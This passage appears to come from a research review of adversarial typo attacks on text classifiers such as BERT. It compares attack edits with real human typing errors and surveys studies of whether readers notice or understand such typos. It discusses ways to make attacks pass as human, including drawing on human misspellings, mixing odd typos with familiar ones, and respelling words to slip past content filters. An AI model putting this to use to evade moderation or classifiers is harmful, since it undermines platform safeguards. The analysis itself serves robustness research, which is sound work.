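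The two insertions are the least like human typos. Zhao and colleagues explain that people usually insert a letter by hitting a neighboring key along with the intended one. *Correcting the Autocorrect* adds that in a collection of 39,171 typos from Twitter, the letters people often inserted by mistake included a, d, e and i, which lie close to the resting fingertips. The attacks' insertions, an exclamation mark in "past" and a capital T in "you", fit neither pattern.

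Restricting replacements to neighboring keys removes the least realistic typos, but typists hit some neighbors far more often than others. Gan and colleagues give the example of a user who means to type s and hits a, w, d, z or x instead, and their attack, ATA, draws from its dictionary of errors with equal probability. Grudin reanalyzed 60,000 typing errors published in 1928 and adjusted them for how common each letter is. The median number of errors per pair of keys was 1,521 for side-by-side keys typed by the same finger, 974 for side-by-side keys typed by two fingers of one hand, and 163 for diagonal neighbors typed by two fingers of one hand.

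ATA's "beec" for "beef" belongs to the last group, because c lies diagonally below f and a different finger normally types it. It fits the keyboard rule, but people make this kind of error six to nine times less often than the kind that would produce "beed" or "beeg". Grudin's own sample of beginners shows the same pattern, with medians of 145, 60 and 1.

The neighbor rule also leaves out mirror-image errors, in which a typist uses the correct finger of the wrong hand, such as typing d for k. These made up 16% of beginners' wrong-key errors and 4% of professionals'. Even these errors tended to produce familiar letter pairs. Students who practiced on a text containing "think", "stroking" and "know" typed d for k 46 times, but only once in "know", where it produced the strange-looking "dnow". ATA has no such tendency, and strange letter pairs may even help an attack if they make the tokenizer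 split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

Kuznetsov and Urdiales found that typos are more common toward the end of a search query. ATA picks a letter at random within the word, so a fifth of its edits to five-letter words affect the first letter. The search by Pruthi and colleagues never changes the first letter, which is realistic, but it never changes the last letter either, so it could never produce "inspird".

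### Errors per text

HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers, most of whom used physical keyboards, left 1.17% wrong. The 37,370 volunteers in *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), who typed on phones, left 2.3% wrong. HotFlip's texts therefore have roughly two to four times as many errors as typical finished typing.

However, people make many more errors than they leave in. In Dhakal and colleagues' smaller sample, replacements, deletions and insertions, including those the typists corrected, add up to 3.1% of characters, and to 5.8% for slow typists. A text altered by HotFlip has about as many errors as a message typed without any corrections.

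Charmer, one of the more efficient attacks, changed BERT's answer with an average of 1.47 edits per sentence. A typist with an error rate of 1.17% leaves one error in about every 85 characters, so one or two in a long sentence would not stand out. DeepWordBug is at the other extreme, with a limit of 30 edits per text.

These comparisons leave out texts with no errors. Kuznetsov and Urdiales cite earlier estimates that 10–15% of web searches contain a misspelling. Every successful attack contains at least one edit, so an attacked text always belongs to that minority.

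### What the rules add and what the search adds

Some differences come from an attack's rules and would disappear if its designers changed those rules. HotFlip produces stray punctuation and capitals in the middle of words because it may use any symbol in its alphabet. ATA also searches for damaging typos, but it never makes these edits because its dictionary doesn't contain them. Designers often adopt human-like rules to disguise an attack. Roth and colleagues describe the aim as making the altered text pass for a badly written document.

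Whether DeepWordBug's typos resemble human ones depends heavily on the rules for changing characters, which differ between two software libraries of attacks. TextAttack uses random letters, much as Gao and colleagues described. OpenAttack by default uses lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin one. Both use the same search, but TextAttack's version produces "compter", while OpenAttack's produces a word that looks correctly spelled on the screen but that no typist could produce by hitting a wrong key on an English keyboard.

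An attack's search also favors whichever permitted edits do the most damage. Sun and colleagues allowed only edits that fit the keyboard, but the keys around o include 9 and 0. They found that wrong-key errors hurt BERT more than any other type and attributed this to unusual strings such as "9wn" for "own". A search with this rule will therefore tend to pick the most unusual typos among those that fit the keyboard.

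### Looking up attack typos in human text

Le and colleagues generated misspellings with four attacks and checked whether people had written them. Two of the attacks were TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The third, VIPER, replaces letters with accented versions, and the fourth, their own ANTHRO, uses misspellings taken from human text.

To build ANTHRO, Le and colleagues gathered more than 18 million texts from nine collections, most of them chosen because they contained offensive language. They gave every word a code for its sound, which keeps the first letters, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. The code also treats lookalikes such as 0 and o as the same character. Words with the same code share a group, so a program can look up "democrats" and find "demokRATs". A limit on edit distance then removes words that sound similar but have very different spellings.

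*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a public tool that uses the same method. The tool's database groups more than two million spellings, including correct ones, under some 400,000 sounds, and it keeps adding new spellings from social media. Many of the misspellings are deliberate, such as "suic1de", which people write to avoid a platform's filter.

The Reddit part of the test covered misspellings of five common offensive words, and a spelling counted as attested only if at least 50 users had used it. The part that used 34 million news comments covered more than 3,000 offensive words.

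| Attack | Attested on Reddit | Attested in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |

Le and colleagues conclude that TextBugger's misspellings are unnatural and that human moderators could easily detect them, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. They also asked readers to compare texts from ANTHRO and TextBugger, which is a more direct test.

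DeepWordBug's 0% result reveals almost nothing about ordinary typos, because the test used lookalike characters from other alphabets. Le and colleagues ran the existing attacks with OpenAttack's default settings, which make DeepWordBug substitute these characters. The number of misspellings fits this, since the attack produced 31 spellings from five words with 32 letters in total, or about one per letter. Replacing each letter with every other letter of the alphabet would have produced 800. The swaps and missing letters that Gao and colleagues designed might have done far better.

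TextBugger's two scores are so far apart partly because the two parts of the test use different words, collection sizes and thresholds. The five words are very common in Reddit's billions of comments, while most of the 3,000 words in the other part must be much rarer. If commenters wrote a word 200 times and misspelled it 5% of the time, they would produce at most 10 different misspellings. TextBugger generated about 50 for each word, so no more than a fifth of them could be attested, even if all 50 were plausible slips.

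The Reddit part has the opposite problem. Its collection is huge, but a typo counts only if 50 people have made the same one in the same word. Popular deliberate respellings pass that threshold easily because people copy them from one another. People respell offensive words more than most, to get them past filters, so the same test on inoffensive words like "garbage" or "Tuesday" might give quite different results.

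ANTHRO's advantage comes partly from how it was tested. All of its spellings came from human text, including about two million comments from Reddit and 12.7 million from news sites. Le and colleagues then looked for those spellings on Reddit and on news sites. ANTHRO's lead shows that its spellings reappear in similar places, which is useful to know about an attack, but it is weak evidence of how realistic other attacks' spellings are.

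The search of the news comments missed 44% of ANTHRO's spellings, although people had written all of them if the collection method worked as intended. Failing to find a spelling is therefore weak evidence that nobody would write it. Still, missed spellings alone can't explain the gap between ANTHRO's score and TextBugger's. If the search missed TextBugger's human-like spellings at the same rate as ANTHRO's, about 13% of TextBugger's spellings would be human-like. That share would be higher if accidental slips are harder to find than deliberate respellings, which seems likely because each particular slip is rarer.

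The percentages also don't show how many attested spellings each attack found. TextBugger produced about 11,000 that occur in the news comments, not far below ANTHRO's 16,000. Its share is low because it generated five times as many spellings in total as ANTHRO. An attacker who filtered TextBugger's output through a large collection of human text would have many attested spellings to choose from.

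An attested spelling also isn't necessarily a typing error. ANTHRO's sound code puts d and f in different groups, so it would not offer "moof" as a misspelling of "mood" even if many people had typed it. The method keeps spellings that sound right, such as deliberate respellings and honest spelling mistakes, but misses many slips of the finger.

### Ordinary edits, unusual selection

Even an attack that made only common human typos would alter different words than a typist would. To measure how much this matters, Sun and colleagues put one keyboard-style typo into each film-review sentence and varied only how the program chose the word.

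| Word with the typo | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No typo | 92.9% |
| The word with the smallest gradient | 91.7% |
| A random word | 86.1% |
| The word with the largest gradient | 69.0% |

The typos came from the same set of edits each time, so the differences come from which words were changed. The figure for random words probably still overstates the harm from accidental typos, because the program tried several typos in each word and kept the most damaging one.

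A typist can't make that choice. Sun and colleagues changed "inspire" to "inspird" in a 14-word sentence. If a word's chance of containing an error grows with the square root of its length, as in Zhao and colleagues' MulTypo, an accidental typo in that sentence would fall on "inspire" about 9% of the time. Typists might eventually produce "inspird", but not reliably in the sentences where it changes the answer.

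Accidental typos are still somewhat more likely to fall on words that matter to a classifier, because people make more typos in long words, and long words are more likely to carry the meaning it relies on than words like "the" or "in".

People who misspell words on purpose come closer to an attack. Someone who writes "suic1de" to avoid a filter has picked the word the filter is most likely to react to, and may try another spelling if the platform removes the post, which is a slow search by hand. This works only where a person can guess which word matters, which is easy for an insult and much harder for a mathematics question.

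### Scoring typos against human errors

A statistical model of human errors could measure how human-like an attack's edits are without relying on whether a particular string has appeared online. Several such models exist. Kuznetsov and Urdiales generate realistic typos from statistics on how common each type of edit is, where in the text errors fall, and which characters people type in place of others. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) also uses only real typos to estimate how likely people are to leave out each key or press it by accident, and which keys they hit instead of the right one.

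The same statistics could score a typo instead of generating one. For a replacement:

probability of the typo = share of replacements among errors × probability of that position × probability of typing the new character for the intended one.

Dividing this by the probability of the same typo under random editing shows whether people are more or less likely to make it than chance would predict. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who mistype e hit d 10% of the time, and that people who mistype d hit a capital P 0.01% of the time. Kuznetsov and Urdiales define random editing as giving each of the four edit types a 25% chance and each of the 52 upper- and lowercase letters a 1 in 52 chance. If we ignore position, "inspird" scores (0.388 ÷ 0.25) × (0.10 × 52), or about 8, and "MooP" scores about 0.008, a thousandth as much.

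Kuznetsov and Urdiales found some evidence that statistics on human typos capture real patterns. They trained one typo corrector on realistic typos and an identical one on random typos. The first corrected 56.8% of the misspelled HubSpot searches and the second 43.7%, but the realistic typos had an advantage because their statistics came from those same searches. On a list of common misspellings from Wikipedia, the rates were closer, at 65.9% and 63.6%.

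No published study appears to have scored adversarial typos in this way. Scoring them would show how far attacks such as ATA, whose rules only look human, depart from real typing. It would not show that an attack had chosen which word to alter, because each typo could score well by itself. To detect that, a researcher would have to check many altered texts to see whether the typos fall on the decisive word more often than accidental ones would, which is about 9% of the time in a sentence like the one about "inspire".

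## Can readers tell adversarial typos from human ones?

Readers find some adversarial typos less human than others, but nobody appears to have tested whether readers can tell adversarial typos from natural ones. A direct test would mix typos chosen by a search with errors that people made. Researchers have instead asked readers four other questions, which can lead to different judgments of the same typo: which of two altered texts looks more human, whether the typos in a sentence look natural, whether they can see an error, and whether a computer has altered the text.

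### Which typos look human

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO, their attack that uses misspellings from online text, with TextBugger, which makes misspellings by rule. They took 200 toxic comments and kept those on which both attacks had fooled BERT. Judges saw each original comment with both altered versions and chose the version they thought a person was more likely to have written. In a separate task, they chose the version that better kept the original meaning. In both tasks, they could answer "Cannot decide."

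One group of judges worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each question. The other group were professional annotators with experience of toxic comments and hate speech. The table shows how strongly each group preferred ANTHRO, where 50% means no preference. It also includes a mixed attack that could use misspellings from either source.

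| Comparison with TextBugger | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO looks more human | 71% | 70% |
| ANTHRO is closer in meaning | 82% | 75% |
| The mixed attack looks more human | 70% | 73% |
| The mixed attack is closer in meaning | 64% | 68% |

The paper's abstract reports these results as gains of 50% for meaning and 40% for human-likeness. Both gains are relative to the 50% expected by chance. On average, the two groups chose ANTHRO as the more human text 70.5% of the time, which is 20.5 percentage points above chance, a relative gain of 41%. For meaning, the average was 78.5%, a relative gain of 57%.

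Each figure in the table is based on only 42 to 51 comparisons. With 48 comparisons, a result of 71% is compatible with a true preference between about 58% and 84%. The judges clearly preferred ANTHRO, but the size of that preference is uncertain.

They accepted "stuupid" as a genuine typo but not "sutpid", and found "faiilure" easier to understand than "faioure". Some relied on spellings they remembered from Reddit or YouTube comments. Some searched Reddit to see how often people used a spelling, and found "kiills" more often than "klils".

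Keyboard evidence suggests that people could make several of the typos that the judges rejected. "Sutpid" swaps t and u, which a trained typist types with different hands, as in most of the swaps that Grudin's professionals made. "Faioure" replaces l with o, and the same finger types both. The same is true of n and j in "ignorajt", another TextBugger typo that judges rejected. Of the examples that Le and colleagues list, "ewited" for "edited" is more convincing as an unlikely slip, because w and d are not neighboring keys.

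The judges seem to have favored doubled letters and spellings that keep the word's sound. Both are common in deliberate respellings, which readers of toxic comments have good reason to expect. But in a work email, "sutpid" might look like a typo and "stuupid" like a joke.

A choice between two texts also can't show whether either would pass as human on its own. One comment in the study read "He is a CHEATER, and the article should say that", and the two altered versions had "CHETAER" and "CHETER". Both could easily be human errors, so a judge who picks "CHETER" may still think a person could have typed "CHETAER".

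The mixed attack looked about as human as ANTHRO. Le and colleagues conclude that a few human-like misspellings are enough to make readers think a person wrote the whole sentence. If so, an attacker could hide odd typos among familiar ones. But the judges compared each attack only with TextBugger, and the samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between ANTHRO and the mixture.

Zhao and colleagues had readers judge each text separately. They took 30 sentences from a collection for testing translation programs and added typos to 15 of them with MulTypo, their keyboard-aware generator, and to the other 15 with a generator that makes the same four kinds of edit but ignores the keyboard. Readers marked the typos in each sentence as natural or unnatural. Twenty-eight readers judged the English sentences, and 15 judged the sentences in each of eleven other languages. The table gives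 the average number of sentences, out of 15, that they accepted as natural.

| Language | Keyboard-aware typos | Layout-blind typos |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 |
| Bengali | 8.87 | 6.20 |
| Hebrew | 9.93 | 7.60 |
| Greek | 8.07 | 5.93 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 |
| Georgian | 8.87 | 7.27 |
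| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

Readers accepted significantly more of the keyboard-aware sentences in every language except Arabic, where they accepted slightly fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. In English, they accepted twice as many.

The instructions probably widened the gap. They defined natural typos as mistakes that people might realistically make on a physical keyboard, and gave errors influenced by the layout or adjacent keys as examples. Judges therefore knew to look for the kind of errors that MulTypo adds. Readers without that hint might have relied on sound or familiarity, as Le and colleagues' judges did.

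Most of the sentences also contained far more typos than people normally leave in. A third of them had typos in 10% of their words, a third in 40% and a third in 70%. Dhakal and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.17% of characters, which is about 7% of words if a word and the space after it take up six characters. Only the lowest of the three levels is close to that. Judges found sentences with more typos less natural, so the average of 10 out of 15 probably understates how often readers would accept one or two keyboard-aware typos.

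Both generators placed their typos at random, without using any model. The experiment shows that readers care which letters an edit involves, but it doesn't test whether they would notice that a search had picked the word. The results suggest that readers would reject more typos from HotFlip and Charmer, which ignore keyboard layout, than from ATA.

A language model was a poor substitute for these judges. Zhao and colleagues gave the same instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and averaged its answers over ten runs. The answers mostly matched people's on which set was more natural but sometimes greatly exaggerated the difference. In Armenian, the model accepted 12.2 of the keyboard-aware sentences and only 0.6 of the layout-blind ones, while people accepted 4.87 of the layout-blind ones.

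### Whether readers see an error at all

Readers can't find a typo unnatural if they don't notice it. Sun and colleagues showed ten people 100 film-review sentences for three seconds each and counted the sentences in which they noticed a typo. A program used keyboard-based rules to put typos in the words most important to BERT's predictions, the least important words, or random words. The table shows the average number of sentences, out of 100, in which readers noticed a typo.

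| Maximum typos per sentence | Random words | Least important words | Most important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 33.4 | 28.7 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 33.4 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 44.2 | 38.7 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 18.8 |

With up to five typos, readers noticed an error more than twice as often when the typos were in random words as when they were in the important ones, so the typos that harmed BERT most were also the hardest for people to see.

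Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the least important words are often very common, such as "the" and "it". People know these words so well that a misspelling like "ut's" stands out. But if that were the main reason, typos in the least important words should have been the easiest to notice. Instead, readers noticed random typos slightly more often at every limit.

The results for a single typo also give this explanation little support. Each text then has exactly one misspelled word, so any difference must come from which word is misspelled. Readers noticed the typo in 15.9 sentences when the word was important and 20.0 when it was random. This gap of about four sentences could easily be noise, since the figure for important words rises by nine when the limit goes from two typos to three, then falls again.

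A better explanation for the large gap at five typos is that the program kept editing the same words. After each typo, it looks again for the word with the largest gradient, which may be the one it just misspelled. Sun and colleagues note that at high limits the most important words already contain typos and the program no longer changes anything new. A sentence with a limit of five typos may therefore have only one or two misspelled words.

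A rough calculation supports this. If a reader has the same chance, p, of noticing each misspelled word, and there are n such words, then

chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p taken from the single-typo results, the 18.8% for important words corresponds to about 1.2 misspelled words per sentence, and the 45.6% for random words to about 2.7. The formula is crude, because a word with several typos should be easier to spot than a word with one, but it shows that a difference in the number of misspelled words could produce the whole gap, even if readers ignored how common the words were.

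The program also stops as soon as BERT's answer changes, which tends to happen earlier when it edits important words. Judging by BERT's accuracy at each limit, sentences that BERT had first classified correctly would receive an average of 3.6 edits in important words and 4.3 in random ones. This difference is too small to explain much of the gap. To find out whether common words make typos more visible, researchers would need to misspell the same number of different words in each version.

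Readers missed a single typo in at least 80% of sentences, wherever it appeared. But they had only three seconds to read a film review of about 20 words, and a moderator reading at a normal pace would catch more. Sun and colleagues also report no result for sentences without typos, so we can't tell how often readers thought they saw an error that wasn't there.

### Whether readers suspect a computer

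Most research on whether readers suspect that a text has been altered concerns attacks that replace whole words. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler, which swaps words for supposed synonyms. In one film review, it changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities". Half the reviews in the test were original and half were altered. Ten judges read each sentence and decided whether it was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

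This figure is the judges' accuracy on altered and original sentences together, but later papers, including the one on closeness by Tonni and colleagues, cite it as the share of TextFooler's texts that judges found suspicious. The judges could have reached it by flagging 69.2% of the altered sentences and 30.8% of the originals, or by flagging fewer of each.

The 378 participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study judged 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals to be computer-altered. If half the texts were altered, these rates would give an accuracy of 69.5%. That is almost identical to Morris and colleagues' result, although Dyrmishi and colleagues' study was much larger and covered nine attacks. Participants flagged between 46.5% and 68.5% of altered texts, depending on the attack.

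Participants flagged 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". This may help typos avoid suspicion, since readers can often recognize a misspelled word immediately, while a phrase like "favours qualities" is confusing even though both words are spelled correctly.

Attackers can also make word substitutions less suspicious by limiting them more strictly. When Morris and colleagues required closer synonyms and correct grammar, the judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%. But TextFooler's success rate against BERT on the same film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, so most of its successful attacks had relied on substitutions that the stricter rules excluded.

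Awkward word substitutions can come from people as well as machines. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a classifier by replacing words, and independent readers found the results about as natural as those of four automatic attacks under similar limits. Replacing words without changing the meaning is apparently hard for people too, whereas they make typos all the time without trying.

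In *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) tested one attack that edits characters, the search by Pruthi and colleagues, and three that replace words. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Dyrmishi and colleagues had readers rate character edits. Tonni and colleagues had crowd workers rate each film-review sentence from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer had altered it). The table groups the ratings for 603 sentences of each kind.

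| Text | Human (1–2) | Uncertain (3) | Altered (4–5) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 6% | 17% | 2.05 |
| Synonyms (Alzantot attack) | 71% | 7% | 22% | 2.23 |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 69% | 9% | 21% | 2.24 |
| Character typos (Pruthi attack) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.55 |
| Words that BERT suggests (BAE attack) | 55% | 9% | 35% | 2.68 |

Readers found the adversarial typos significantly more suspicious than the original text or the two synonym attacks, but they still judged typo sentences to be human twice as often as they judged them to be altered. If half of the uncertain answers counted as "altered", readers would be right about 57% of the time on an even mix of typo sentences and originals, which is not much better than guessing.

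This is despite conditions that encouraged suspicion. Readers were told that an algorithm had changed characters or words in some sentences to fool another computer system, and four out of five sentences in each batch were altered. The typo attack could also change up to half the words in a sentence, far more than the one or two edits that such attacks often need. Readers would probably have been less suspicious of sentences with a single typo.

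The comparison was with the original reviews rather than reviews with natural typing errors, so some of the extra suspicion may apply to any misspelling. Readers also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 63 typo sentences, and all three agreed on only seven.

These ratings only partly support Dyrmishi and colleagues' view that people easily detect character edits. Noticing a typo is detecting the edit in one sense, but most of these readers did not conclude that a computer had made it.

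### Why the questions get different answers

If asked about Sun and colleagues' sentence "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", a careful reader will say that it contains an error, but will probably also say that a person wrote it, because people often make such slips. Whether the reader thinks someone altered it depends on what "altered" means. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that a program had replaced some words with others, which doesn't describe "ut's" very well. Tonni and colleagues' instructions mentioned changed characters, so under those instructions the typo would be evidence of tampering.

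The answer format also matters. Morris and colleagues made judges choose between "real" and "computer-altered", and the judges were right 69.2% of the time about TextFooler. On the five-point scale, with uncertain answers treated as before, readers would have been right only about 53% of the time about the same attack. Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of film reviews, though not necessarily from the same reviews. One possible reason for the difference is that readers with a slight doubt can choose 2 instead of 1 on a scale, but may answer "computer-altered" when they have only two options.

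The share of texts counted as suspicious also depends on the cutoff chosen on the rating scale. If only a rating of 1 counts as unsuspicious, readers suspected 76% of the typo sentences instead of 30%, but also 61% of the originals. The share of altered texts that readers suspect therefore means little without the corresponding share for unaltered ones.

Showing readers the original changes their task again, and some edits that look large beside it go unnoticed without it. Tonni and colleagues asked readers to rate how close the TextFooler film reviews from the suspicion study were to the originals, showing each pair side by side with the changed words in color. Readers rated 34% of the pairs 4 or 5, toward the "very different" end of the scale. In the suspicion study, where readers saw only the altered reviews, they rated just 21% as probably or certainly altered.

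People reading everyday messages also have no reason to expect an attack. Suppose one message in a thousand contains adversarial typos, and a moderator flags 30% of those and 17% of the rest, the rates from the five-point scale. The moderator would flag nearly 570 innocent messages for every attack caught. Moderators who are not looking for tampering would probably flag fewer innocent messages but also miss more attacks.

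A direct test would show readers sentences with one typo each, half natural typing errors and half chosen by an attack, without telling them that a program made any of the typos. It could use attacks with and without keyboard limits, to separate the effect of odd-looking edits from the effect of which word is changed. Readers might well pick out "mooP" as an attack, but they would have little chance with "inspird".

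## Do readers still understand text with adversarial typos?

A typo that looks human can still change what a text means, and the correct answer may then change too. "The tablets are not safe" is one letter away from "The tablets are now safe". A classifier that gives different answers to these two sentences has made no mistake, but an attack program would count the change as a success. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of model errors only if the correct answers stay the same after the texts are altered.

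In most tests, people have done nearly as well on altered text as on clean text. But the largest tests asked people only to identify the text's topic or the opinion it expressed, which readers can often work out without the misspelled word.

### Choosing a label

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 600 news reports by topic, with 150 reports from each of four topics. The researchers' classifier had sorted all 600 correctly, but HotFlip then added typos to half of them that made the classifier get them wrong. At least three workers labeled each report. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean reports and 85.71% on the altered ones. The two halves contained different reports, so the gap of 1.78 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

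Even if the gap is real, it is small. Workers who understood nothing in a report would still guess its topic correctly a quarter of the time. If each altered report were either as clear as before or completely unreadable, the unreadable share would be

1.78 ÷ (87.49 − 25) = 0.028, or about 3%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' test supports the claim that readers can still identify the topic of a text with adversarial typos, but not their stronger conclusion that the typos rarely change the meaning of a sentence.

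Li and colleagues' test of TextBugger has the same limitation. They had 297 crowd workers label film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The workers gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Nearly all the wrong answers, on both kinds of text, concerned a few ambiguous passages.

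Li and colleagues also asked the workers to mark anything suspicious. The workers found 30.1% of TextBugger's changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Added spaces were the easiest changes to find and synonyms the hardest. The low detection rate helps an attacker who wants to avoid attention, but it is weak evidence about understanding, because a reader can judge a long review correctly while skipping the misspelled word.

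### Restoring the text

Writing out the original sentence is a harder test, because readers have to recover every word. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) used this test in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* to study VIPER, which replaces letters with accented or similar-looking characters. Six university employees and students restored sentences in which VIPER had replaced each character with a probability of up to 80%. Even at 80%, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

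When VIPER only added accents, people restored 75% of the sentences exactly. They copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences exactly, because they made mistakes such as typing the wrong kind of quotation mark. The 75% is therefore not evidence that the accents made the sentences harder to read.

Recovering 93% of letters can also leave many words wrong. If the errors were spread evenly, readers would get every letter of a five-letter word right about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). Eger and colleagues note that numbers were especially hard to recover. In one of their examples, "4,320" cars appears to have become "4,370", and a reader could not tell from the sentence that the figure is wrong.

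VIPER chooses characters at random and most of its replacements are not typing errors, so these results apply only loosely to adversarial typos. *From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) presents Zéroe, a benchmark with a wider range of changes, including shuffled letters, missing vowels, keyboard errors and real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Eger and Benz did not test readers. They assume, based on earlier research, that people can cope with most of these changes, except for words whose letters are completely shuffled.

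That exception affects how to read their results. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, classified how two sentences relate to each other with 90.4% accuracy on clean text. When the program fully shuffled 80% of the words, accuracy fell to 38.4%, close to guessing among the three possible answers. People might have done badly too, so without a human score on the same sentences, nobody can tell how much of the fall reflects a weakness in the model.

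Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, later tested people on altered sentences from a slightly modified version of Zéroe. They took 40 sentences for each of nine kinds or combinations of changes, plus 40 unaltered ones, and had four of 27 crowd workers restore each sentence. The workers struggled with fully shuffled words but handled spellings based on sound better than Keller and colleagues' own typo corrector. When workers failed, they often still wrote fluent text. One worker produced "hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder" from a badly damaged sentence that originally began "china gives us regulators access". Readers who cannot recover the meaning may thus settle on a wrong one instead of giving up.

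### Comparing two versions

In *PromptRobust* (first released as PromptBench), Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instructions given to chat models. Five evaluators compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and, on average, judged just over 85% to have the same meaning. The main text gives the figure as at least 85% of the subjects, but it must refer to judgments, because a share of five people can only be a multiple of 20%. The figure covers synonyms and rewording as well as typos, so it is not a score for typos alone.

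The evaluators accepted an instruction containing "deciRe if it is grammXatically correct", which is easy to understand. They also accepted one that asked the model to resolve a mathematical "answer" instead of a "question", so they may have been lenient. Like the people who compared texts for Le and colleagues, they could see the original, which made their task easier because they did not have to work out a word such as "decide" from "deciRe" alone.

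### The rule about first and last letters

Pruthi and colleagues did not test whether readers understood their typos. They based their rule about first and last letters on a 1976 thesis by Graham Rawlinson and later work on jumbled letters. Many people know the idea from an internet message that cited a nonexistent Cambridge study to claim that letter order hardly matters as long as the first and last letters stay in place.

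In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked people's eye movements as they read sentences with swapped letters, to measure how much the swaps slowed reading. The table uses the reading speeds given in a summary called *jumbled letters*.

| Position of the swapped letters | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 255 | None |
| Middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
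| End of the word | 189 | 26% |
| Start of the word | 163 | 36% |

The outer letters clearly affect reading speed, but they seem to matter less for understanding. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, swapping letters at any position slowed readers, yet readers answered 96% of comprehension questions correctly on average, with no significant difference between normal and altered sentences. A rule that leaves the outer letters unchanged therefore mainly helps people read faster.

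Keeping each word's first and last letters in place doesn't guarantee readable text either. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research center in Cambridge, gives the counterexample "rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint". The phrase is hard to read, and "Brain" has become the name "Brian". Dropping one inner letter can also turn an "immortal" film into an "immoral" one. Pruthi and colleagues assume that one or two edits never change whether a review is positive, but their rules would allow this edit.

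Most of this research concerns swapped letters, while HotFlip mainly replaces letters. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) showed people road signs in a driving simulation and asked whether each one contained a real word. People found "Hihgway", with two letters swapped, harder to reject than "Hifpway", with the same two letters replaced. Swapping letters evidently leaves a word closer to the original than replacing them does, so text with replaced letters is probably harder to read than results on jumbled words suggest.

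Swapped letters slow reading more when the spaces between words are missing, which matters for attacks that delete spaces. In *Reading without spaces*, swapped letters slowed reading aloud from 157 to 133 words per minute (15%) when the text had spaces, and from 103 to 72 (30%) when it didn't. Charmer can edit both letters and spaces, but its one or two edits per sentence should slow readers far less.

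### Weighing both sides of a translation

Translation makes the problem easier to see, because a program that receives a different sentence ought to produce a different translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, require an attack to preserve the meaning of the source text while destroying the meaning of the translation. They measure the damage to the translation by comparing it with a human reference translation before and after the attack:

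relative loss = (old score − new score) ÷ old score.

If the score does not fall, the loss is zero. They then add the similarity between the original and altered source texts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

success = source similarity + relative loss.

A total above 1 means the translation lost more than the source did. In one French sentence about lawsuits, the attack produced "Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent". The source similarity was 0.81, but the translation shrank to "de plus" and lost 84% of its score. The total of 1.65 rightly counts as a clear success, since a French reader would have little trouble with those three typos.

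Michel and colleagues used human ratings to test which automatic score best reflects meaning. Raters compared 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences on a six-level scale, from "completely different" or meaningless to equivalent and well formed. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. The best automatic score was chrF, which compares short runs of characters. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.586 overall but only 0.383 for sentences altered by swapping letters, where it accounted for about 15% of the variation in the ratings (0.383²).

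One of their examples shows that chrF can misjudge both the source and the translation. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which is still easy to read, but the source similarity was only 0.54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", which omits the month, but its score did not fall. The method therefore counts the attack as a failure, even though the typos were readable and harmed the translation.

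Across the languages and programs that Michel and colleagues tested, letter swaps were the only attack whose average total was always above 1. Replacing words, even with similar ones, damaged the source more. Part of the swaps' advantage may come from chrF, because a swap leaves most runs of characters unchanged. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also compared the change in the source with the change in the translation, and found low success rates on the newer translation models of that time.

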